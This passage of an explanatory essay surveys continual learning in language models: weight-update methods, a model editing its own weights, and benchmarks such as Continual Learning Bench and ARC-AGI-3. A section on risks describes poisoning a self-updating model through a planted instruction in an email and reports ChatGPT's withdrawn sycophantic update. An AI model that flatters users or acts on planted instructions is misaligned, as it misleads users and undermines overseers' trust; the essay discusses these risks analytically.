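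The researchers taught 542 facts to three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The models answered 65% to 79% of the questions correctly with Synapse, and 54% to 63% when the facts were in the prompt instead. With facts in the prompt, the models got 91% of simple questions right but only 33% of questions about consequences, such as how a disaster would affect the economy. With Synapse, they did far better on consequences but worse on simple questions, mainly because they got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this. A system that combines weight updates with external memory therefore looks more promising than either alone.

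Part of Synapse's advantage comes from answering more of the questions. When the facts were in the prompt, the models declined to answer 44% of the questions about consequences, and a stronger model might have attempted them without training.

Synapse also needs a lot of training material. For 542 facts, GPT-4.1 wrote about 235,000 words of articles and 28,000 question pairs, or roughly 430 words and 52 pairs per fact. The models' scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The models learned all the facts in one batch, and Inc. Russia notes that nobody has yet tested Synapse on continuous updates from real news.

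### A model that edits its own weights

All of these methods change weights through training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked training and let a model edit its weights directly. They gave the model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a workspace where it could write programs to read and change its own weights. In each session, it could run itself up to 20 times to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems.

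The model found that it usually failed because it ran out of tokens before finishing. On one problem, the original version repeated the same sentence 549 times. The model's best edit slightly raised one setting in all 48 layers that keep a running summary of earlier text. By the model's account, this makes the summaries fade faster, so it gets stuck less often. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

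That was the best of eight sessions. In five of them, the model withdrew its edits or found none worth keeping. In the other three, it submitted edits that gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant. Two sessions under an earlier version of the rules had also produced nothing. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The paper's statement that the model "keeps getting better" means only that each submitted edit was better than the one it replaced.

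Smaller models failed completely. The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show any loss.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a few rows of weights in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model with noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. The undamaged model examined the copy, found the faulty table of weights and limited its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The repair also worked on image problems, which the model had not used to find the repair.

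These diagnoses are impressive, but they don't show that a model can learn new facts this way. A model can find a malfunction by examining itself, but it can't find out which currency a client uses. The best edit let the model finish more of its answers but taught it no new mathematics. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment at MIT. GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by stopping it from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

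### What stands between these results and a product

No major lab appears to ship a product yet that updates a model's weights from one person's use, since the published accounts of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mention no such updates. A lab could still be using them internally. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. If he meant weight updates in a product, less than a month remains for the prediction to come true.

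Even Anthropic's "dreaming" research, published on November 6, changes a model's notes, not its weights. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, playing a Pokémon game, recorded a building on the wrong side of a mountain and so fell off the same ledge three times. Between sessions, it compared its notes with the full record of the game and corrected the mistake. It then got across the mountain. A mistake in its weights would have been much harder to find and correct.

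The methods differ most in how they handle the steps around the update.

| Method | Where the material comes from | Check for damage | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | The problem itself | Hardly needed | It disappears after the answer |
| Cartridges, Doc-to-LoRA | A document that someone supplies | None built in | Remove the attachment |
| SEAL | A passage that someone supplies | Questions about that passage | Restore an earlier copy |
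| Sleep | Text the model reads while awake | Comparison with the model before the update | Restore an earlier copy |
| Synapse | Facts that the researchers choose | General tests after training | Restore an earlier copy |
| Self-edited weights | The model's own graded answers | Reserved mathematics problems | Reverse the edit |

Restoring an earlier copy works, but it also removes everything the model has learned since.

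The cost of serving separate weights to each user is mostly an engineering problem. Storing a full private copy of a 140-gigabyte model for each of a million users would take 140 million gigabytes. A LoRA addition with 1% as many weights would take 1.4 gigabytes per user, and smaller ones are possible. Serving software can run many users' requests through the same shared weights and apply each user's addition separately. Patel's estimate of a hundredfold cost applies to full private weights, so small additions avoid most of it. Training could cost more than storage if every new fact needs 52 practice questions.

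**Privacy and deletion.** If each user has a separate addition to the model's weights, the company can delete everything it has learned about a user by deleting one file. Deleting a single fact is harder, but the company could do it slowly by retraining the addition on records that leave the fact out. Once a fact is in weights that all users share, removing it without damaging anything else is an open scientific problem, according to Search Engine Journal. Yet experience would be most valuable if it were shared. Patel argues that labs are throwing away their best data by not learning from use. An employee who has handled fifty clients can apply what she learned about invoicing to the next one without revealing which clients pay in euros. None of the methods described here has been shown to separate the general lesson from the private detail.

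If a model updates its weights while in use, someone could corrupt it by planting a false instruction in an email it reads or by repeatedly rewarding a bad answer. A person can find such an instruction in a notes file, but in the weights it could affect later answers without leaving a readable trace. Honest feedback can also do harm. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Engineers can limit who may teach the system and keep what it learns from each user separate, but telling a sincere correction from a manipulative one is a scientific problem, because the system often cannot independently check what is true.

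**Repeated safety testing.** A company now tests a model before release and can assume that its weights won't change afterwards. Goodhart says that trust in today's AI depends on this, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. The Rio Times points out that an updated model is no longer the version that passed review. A company can run a short automatic test after each update, but the experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that such a test may reveal little. Two edits each gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but on the new problems one gained 0.5 points and the other gained 6.6.

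Small losses could also add up. That test had a margin of error of more than two points either way, so it would usually miss an update that lowered the score by one point, and twenty such updates would lower it by twenty. Engineers can guard against this by comparing each version with the original and by testing more when it matters. But a test only covers the behaviour its designers thought to include, and nobody yet knows how to show that a small change in the weights hasn't created a new behaviour that is rare and dangerous. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every self-edited model before anyone uses it. That is practical for one shared model updated monthly, but not for a million private models updated every night.

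## Measuring whether a system improves with experience

A system can store its experience in notes or in its weights, but either way it has learned only if that experience makes it better at later work. A high score alone doesn't show this. Suppose two assistants each get 70 of 100 invoices right after six months on the job. If the first got 70 right on its first day and the second got 50, only the second has learned anything.

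A rising score is better evidence, but it can mislead because the later tasks may be easier. One improvement also doesn't show that more will follow. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that researchers usually tune an agent against a fixed benchmark and then report the improvement as if it were a stable property of their method.

### Gain and normalized gain

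To separate learning from ability, the tester runs the system once with its experience (stateful) and once as a stateless baseline. Whatever makes a task easy or hard for that system affects both runs, so the difference should come from experience:

gain = stateful score − stateless score.

Raw gains are hard to compare, because a system that starts at 0.90 out of 1 can gain at most 0.10. Normalized gain therefore divides by the room for improvement:

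normalized gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score).

If a system scores 0.70 with its experience and 0.50 without it, and the maximum is 1, its normalized gain is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. Experience gave it 40% of the possible improvement. Education researchers used the same measure in the 1990s to compare physics courses.

| Without memory | With memory | Gain | Normalized gain |
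|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

As the last row shows, the measure exaggerates tiny losses when a system starts close to the maximum score, so it works best on tasks that systems do badly at first.

### Six jobs with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench*, which researchers at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI published in June 2026, applies this comparison to six kinds of work.

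| Task | What a system can discover | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a database | How the database names and stores things | 40 questions |
| Fixing bugs in two software projects | Where the important code and tests are | 19 bugs |
| Monitoring radio channels | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 90 scans |
| Forecasting survival from a fictional disease | What five biased studies have in common | 20 reports |
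| Playing poker | The fixed habits of three opponents | 120 hands |
| Forecasting furniture sales | How fast sales grow by product and city | 12 forecasts |

Each task had to meet three conditions. Systems had to start well below the maximum score, the problems had to share a pattern that no model could know from its training, and the early problems had to reveal something useful about the later ones. The researchers couldn't simply combine questions from existing benchmarks, because those questions are meant to be independent of one another. Two or three experts in each field also checked that the work was realistic, that early discoveries would help later, and that a learner should measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review.

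The database task shows how this works. The database holds Amazon reviews of office products, electronics and musical instruments. The researchers shortened its column names, so that "vrf" marks a verified purchase, and stored electronics prices in cents but all other prices in dollars. They also added misleading columns, such as an outdated average rating. The agent has to find all this out by running queries, with a limit of 15 per question. A correct answer scores

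1 − queries used / 15,

and a wrong one scores 0.

Question 8 requires counting the verified purchases in electronics. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. If an agent without memory needs three queries, it scores 0.80.

After question 20, the researchers change the database, and the agent has to notice. For example, they add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old column in place. An agent that keeps using the old column gives wrong answers but gets no error message. The task tests both whether a system learns and whether it revises what it knows.

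The other tasks also change partway through, though sometimes the only change is in what the agent can see. The radio channels stay the same, but more of them become active in each stage. In poker, two of the opponents leave and later return, which tests whether the agent still knows how to beat them.

### What the systems gained

The researchers tested five models, each with one or more ways of carrying experience forward. Full context keeps the whole record in the context window. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at every step. Mem0, a memory tool, extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons, and the programming agent Claude Code summarizes long conversations. The table gives normalized gains for eight of the twelve systems, taken from the paper and from *Continual Learning Bench*'s online leaderboard in late November 2026.

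| Memory | Model | Paper | Leaderboard | Cost of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
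| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The paper concludes that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost the most and gained little, and the notepad did worse than full context with two of the three models that used both. But Mem0 matched full context in both gain and cost with the same model. On the leaderboard, Mem0 ranks third by gain, 3.5 points ahead of full context with GPT-5.4, although the paper's margins of error for these two systems are larger than that gap. The leaderboard's raw scores for radio monitoring match the paper's exactly, so its percentages probably differ because it combines the tasks in another way, not because of new tests.

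Gains also vary widely across the six tasks, which the average does not show. For Sonnet 4.6 with full context, the normalized gains calculated from the paper's totals are 71% on sales forecasting, 23% to 25% on the database, radio and software tasks, 7% on disease forecasting and 3% on poker. Without sales forecasting, the average would be about 16%. The sales task provides only one store's records from the previous year, so a system that keeps the old records can fit a statistical model to far more data. Systems seem to gain most when they can reuse old observations directly, and least when they have to infer a rule from them, such as an opponent's betting habits.

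In poker, five of the twelve systems played worse with their memory than without it. Sonnet 4.6 won 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand when its notepad was wiped before each hand, but only 1.0 when it could keep its notes.

Gain alone can also be misleading. On disease forecasting, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest score. Its notes raised its score from −1.58 to −0.78, still below the 0 it would have got by reporting the current study's average for every group of patients.

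The measured gains are somewhat noisy because the researchers ran each baseline only once, although they averaged most of the stateful scores over five runs. On the software task, GPT-5.4's baseline ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points out of 19, depending on which memory system the researchers had wiped. Mem0 had the largest gain on that task partly because its baseline was the lowest.

The 25.4% is also measured against a maximum that no learner could reach, so it doesn't mean a quarter of what a person would learn. To get the maximum on the database task, a system would have to answer every question correctly without running a query, including the first question about a database it had never seen. A human score would be a more realistic standard, but the leaderboard doesn't have one yet. Snorkel says it is working on one for some of the tasks.

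### How the learning failed

The researchers also split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent can rely only on earlier experience. Plasticity, in this benchmark, is the gain on the remaining problems, after the agent has seen some of the new situation. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same situation. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the most stability but adapted less well to new information.

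One agent's sales forecasts show what low stability looks like. After scoring 0.945, the agent decided it had predicted too many king-size bed frames for New York and lowered its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. It then scored 0.936, decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. It reacted to each new result and ignored the long-run demand it had already seen.

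Another agent failed in the opposite way on disease forecasting. Its notepad covered several earlier studies, but the latest one hadn't measured the traits that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent decided these groups didn't apply and gave all of them the same three survival figures. The task was designed so that the earlier studies would fill such gaps.

These faults resemble the ones in notes and playbooks, where models relied on outdated entries and misjudged their own lessons. But all the models in this test date from April 2026 or earlier, and the leaderboard still has only the paper's twelve systems. The same site lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks, but how much they gain from experience on the six tasks is unknown.

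### The forgetting matrix

*Continual Learning Bench* did not test any method that updates the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July 2026 study led by Berkeley researchers, compares these methods with prompts and playbooks. Its main tool is the forgetting matrix, a table showing how well a system does on every task after each stage of learning. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

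| | Invoices | Refunds | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After learning invoices | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After learning refunds | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| After learning contracts | 50 | 65 | 80 |

Reading down a column shows what happens to one skill. The system reaches 70 on invoices and then falls to 50 as it learns other things. Write R(i, k) for the score on task k after stage i, with stage 0 meaning before any learning, and K for the number of tasks. Backward transfer measures what later learning does to earlier skills:

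backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over every task except the last.

In the example, this is the average of 50 − 70 and 65 − 75, or −15. A negative result means the system has forgotten something.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier learning helps with a task that the system hasn't studied yet:

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over every task except the first.

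Here it is the average of 40 − 30 and 45 − 30, or 12.5. As before, the gain compares a system that has experience with the same system before it had any. This is the more demanding measure because memorized answers raise it only if they apply to the new task.

### Eight methods, four kinds of change

The study used Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba with 8 billion weights, and turned its reasoning mode off. It compared eight ways of learning.

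| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt, which a model rewrites, keeping the versions that score best |
| ACE | A playbook of lessons |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All the weights, using supplied answers |
| SDFT | All the weights, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
| GRPO | All the weights, using rewards for correct answers |
| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the better of the model's own answers |
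| Cartridges | A small trained cache for each stage |
| In-place test-time training | Weights in a few layers, reset after each input |

**New domains.** The model worked through 500 examples each of tool use, finance questions and biology, in that order. With GEPA, its finance performance quickly improved by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE also improved and then declined, though somewhat less. SDFT and SDPO both finished above their starting scores in finance and biology. Cartridges and test-time training learned little. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the forgetting may have been of the format rather than the subject.

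For each of three periods, the researchers trained the model on 500 facts that had changed between copies of Wikipedia, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones. Of the methods tested, GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.24 out of 1 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. The paper calls this kind of failure "catastrophic memorizing," meaning that a method that preserves old beliefs fails to update the ones it should and damages others.

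An appendix undermines much of this result. Many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting or list order. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer appeared to damage unchanged facts. But SDFT and supervised fine-tuning didn't learn the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO did slightly better, reaching about 0.22 by the last period, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline.

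Even the best of these scores are very low, which may be partly due to the set-up. Training was brief, with about 16 weight updates per stage. The paper also lists the 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, training could hardly have taught the model the facts it was tested on. GEPA had an advantage because its rewards came from the set that contains the test facts. The original SDFT taught a model new facts well in the disaster experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, so the poor results here don't show that weight updates can't teach facts.

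**Gradual drift.** The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020 in order. ACE did better on past years but failed on future ones, while GRPO got worse on both. SDFT raised accuracy on future years from roughly 50% to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, and only one future year remained by the end of training. The 62% figure therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the gain could be chance.

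In a copy of Gmail, an agent had to complete a chain of dependent steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, a larger Qwen model with 32 billion weights completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Without training, the 8-billion-weight model completed no chain of three or more steps. After training on a larger model's successful runs, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains, but it was learning from the larger model's experience rather than its own. The researchers did not set aside new chains to test the playbook, so its improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

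The researchers warn that the methods might rank differently on larger models or models that reason before answering. Two of the results depend heavily on the model's ability, since GEPA and ACE need a model that can diagnose its own mistakes and SDFT is known to work better as models get larger. The exact scores and ranking are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. But a method suited to one kind of change can probably be wrong for another in these models too, because anything that pulls a model towards its old answers will preserve skills and slow corrections, whatever the model's size.

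The study also concludes that prompt-based methods alone are not enough in most of its settings. But none of the eight methods looks up the current fact and puts it in the context window, which would be the obvious way to handle a changed Wikipedia page. The comparison therefore shows the limits of rewriting a prompt or playbook, but not of external memory in general.

### Controlling what carries over

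A sequence of tasks can also give a misleadingly low gain if its tasks have nothing in common. *AgentCL* (June 2026), by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, addresses this with sequences in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. For instance, an early task might be to write a program that reads a company's sales files, and a later one to make a forecast from the same files. The paper compares these sequences with ordinary ones, which don't guarantee this overlap.

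They tested several designs of external memory on coding, research and reasoning tasks. On ordinary sequences, bad memory designs did almost as well as good ones. The designs differed more clearly on the controlled sequences in how well they picked up new material. On ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse.

In the banking test by Tablan and colleagues, lessons from one task did little to help with the others, and they suggested that each task depended on a separate rule. A controlled sequence could check that explanation, because the researchers would know which lessons should help. But controlled sequences are also the easiest case for a memory system. In a real job, Tuesday's work may not reuse Monday's, and part of the skill is recognizing when it does.

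Researchers have since applied the same idea to other kinds of work. *ContinualSkillBench* (August 2026) has 100 connected tasks in each of five fields, arranged by difficulty. Doing the tasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and field. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) lets an agent practise two basic tasks before a harder one that combines them. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) arranges professional assignments in five-level ladders. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) follows agents through a series of machine-learning research projects and measures how earlier projects affect where the agents start, what they try and how well they finish.

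### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system can learn something new. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 with 135 games, all of which people had solved.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each level is

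score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The baseline comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so most people would score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

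Models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores between March and September 2026. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept | 99.9% |
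| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

Part of the improvement came from what the testing software let models remember. OpenAI found that the standard software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old record instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

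ARC Prize's own tests show that, for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, what it could remember between moves affected its score far more than how long it thought about each one. At its highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With its working state preserved and reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%.

Hamza Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% also depended on its provider's own memory settings. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts such settings if the company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for this test. The Decoder quotes him as conceding "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

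By this measure, the best models now learn a new game at least as efficiently as people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort and with its reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage. The result is direct evidence against the view that models always need more experience than people.

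But each game starts afresh. A high score shows that a model can learn the rules in level one and use them in level six, but not that it would play its hundredth game better because of the first 99, or remember the first one next month. The games are also predictable and have a definite goal. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also says the results don't prove that Astra has reached human-level intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

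### Where the tests agree and conflict

The tests broadly show that systems can learn from experience within one setting while the record of that experience is available to them, and that the original record is usually more useful than a summary. Full context did better than ACE and most notepads on the six jobs, and Astra played much better with its working state than with notes it had selected. Systems are less reliable at carrying lessons into a changed or unfamiliar setting, and memory can make them perform worse than they would without it.

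The two results on summaries are compatible because they compare summaries with different alternatives. OpenAI improved GPT-5.6 Sol's play by summarizing old moves instead of deleting them. On the six jobs, most systems did better with the whole record than with a summary.

The scores conflict more sharply. A best result of 25.4% on *Continual Learning Bench* suggests that models learn poorly from experience, while 100% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they learn better than most people. The tests measure different things, since only the six jobs include changes that make old knowledge wrong. The models also differ. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% on the six jobs and scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same spring. Its successor now scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

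Rerunning the six jobs with current models could therefore give a very different result, though not necessarily a higher gain. A stronger model would also do better with its memory wiped, for example by finding the right database table with fewer queries. Its gain would rise only if experience closed a larger share of the remaining gap.

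## Whether human-level intelligence needs human-like learning

A system that already knew enough when it started a job could outperform most employees, even if it did badly on every test of learning from experience. So people who agree about the test results can still disagree about whether machines need to learn as people do, by drawing lasting lessons from a little experience at a time.

### Why employers value experience

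Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that machines do need this. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Employees are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise.
2. A user can't teach a language model this way. She can only rewrite its instructions, and instructions don't convey everything that practice does.
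3. So models won't replace most employees until they can learn on the job, however good they are at the start.

His evidence is mostly his own experience. He rated models 5 out of 10 at tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays, which are short, purely language-based tasks that should suit them. His human editors became very good by noticing small things about what his audience likes, without anyone building training exercises for them. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even without further progress, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years.

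In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that the labs pay for training exercises in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this is pointless if AI models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involves judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides and then another for the next small task, whereas a person learns each task from a few remarks.

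The argument about the labs is the weaker of the two. Schools teach spreadsheets to people who could learn them at work, because teaching a common skill once is more efficient. A lab that expected its models to learn on the job would have the same reason to train common skills in advance. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals, but answers that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. That may well be true, but it repeats the June argument, which the labs' spending does not strengthen.

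Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied more bluntly in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He called the loss of Patel's preferences at the end of a session a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel had set up his tools badly. Later products have largely proved Mowshowitz right about taste and style, since ChatGPT and Claude now carry many preferences from one chat to the next. The agents on the simulated island also passed on a physical trick through written notes alone, but in the simulated bank, lessons from one task helped little with the others. Instructions evidently convey more than the saxophone comparison suggests, though less than an editor learns in six months.

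### Skills that nobody can rehearse

By June 2026 Patel had a second argument, against what he sees as the labs' main strategy. The labs hope that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will make them general problem solvers that can pick up anything else within a session. Patel objects that many important skills can't be practiced this way, and he asks what training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. A thousand copies of a model can't each run the same company from the same starting point, or fight the same election. The results arrive months or years later and don't show which decisions were responsible. A model would have to learn such skills from scarce and ambiguous experience, and Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people.

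Optimists argue, in Patel's fair summary, that training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions, so its inefficiency hardly matters if the finished model learns quickly within each session. The disagreement then depends on whether practice on tasks that labs can simulate carries over to tasks that they can't. Patel doubts it does, partly because Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, because Amodei was describing a mismatch between two lengths of text, which is weak evidence about whether skills carry over from programming to politics.

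Results from 2026 suggest that skills carry over better than Patel feared, though not yet in the fields he names. His example of slow progress was computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, in simulations allowing about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. This progress is compatible with Patel's account, because he had predicted rapid improvement once models could build realistic copies of common applications to practise on.

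Robotics is a harder case for his view. In December 2025 he pointed out that a person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice. He reasoned that the hardware is therefore good enough, and that companies have to collect examples from a thousand homes only because they lack a human-like learner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. It beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and its skills extended to tasks it had never explicitly trained on. A general model can apparently make substantial progress in robotics without learning as a person does. But the test was a simulation, and the improvement came with a new release, not from a robot's own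 practice.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tried something close to Patel's hardest case. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes telling the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. This is what one would hope for from a well-informed newcomer, but a launch can't show whether the model would notice in month five that customers wanted something else, which is Patel's question.

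A reader's comment beneath Patel's December essay offers a better reply. It considers what thousands of copies of a model could learn together, rather than whether one model can learn like one employee. The copies could find out which skill they lack, build a practice environment for it and train on that. They might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting it, they would still learn the job sooner. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't work for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. It also wouldn't work for knowledge that belongs to one employer, since only the copies serving this client will hear about the euros.

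### How far fixed weights can go

Patel's third argument is that a model can't just keep adding to its context. People compress what they learn instead of keeping a growing store of raw records, and he thinks this compression helps them generalize. He compares a model's exact recall of its context to that of the rare people who can recite tables of random numbers years later.

Cheaper caches have weakened the objection that keeping the whole record costs too much, and the record can't grow forever because jobs end. The point about compression is more interesting, but the evidence so far is against compressing. In the grid-puzzle experiment, a model did better with raw records than with the lessons it drew from them, and full context beat most notepads and playbooks on the six jobs. Patel may be right that human learning depends on good compression. If so, today's models lack an important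 ability, and keeping the whole record is the best available substitute.

A more theoretical argument is that a network with fixed weights can't reproduce a long process of learning. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, started with random weights and became an expert by playing millions of games against itself, updating its weights as it went. Suppose a developer trains a language model to predict AlphaZero's moves at every stage of this history, then freezes the model and asks it to continue. It might play like AlphaZero as a beginner or as an expert. But to keep improving as AlphaZero did, it would have to work out what AlphaZero's weights would become after a million more updates, without changing its own. In-context learning can reproduce a few steps of such training, but probably not a million. By analogy, a model trained on human writing can imitate what an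 expert knows but can't reproduce the twenty years of learning that made her an expert.

The argument is sound within its scope, but it doesn't apply to a system that updates its weights in use, such as Google's Hope. Labs also train models with reinforcement learning, so the models do more than imitate, but this training also stops before release. It is hard to judge how much of an expert's growth resembles a million small updates. AlphaZero learns very little from one game, while a person can learn a theorem from one sentence, even if it took someone years to find. A model that can write down its results and reread them may need far fewer updates.

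Mathematics provides a test of whether human-level intelligence needs human-like learning. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and solved it. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

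So a model with fixed weights can produce ideas that weren't in its training text, and many copies working together can build a long argument. But the proofs answer questions that mathematicians had already posed, in a subject the models were trained on thoroughly and where a wrong step is unusually easy to detect. They don't show that such models could found a new field and then think in its terms, as people do over a generation.

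### Sutton and others who put learning first

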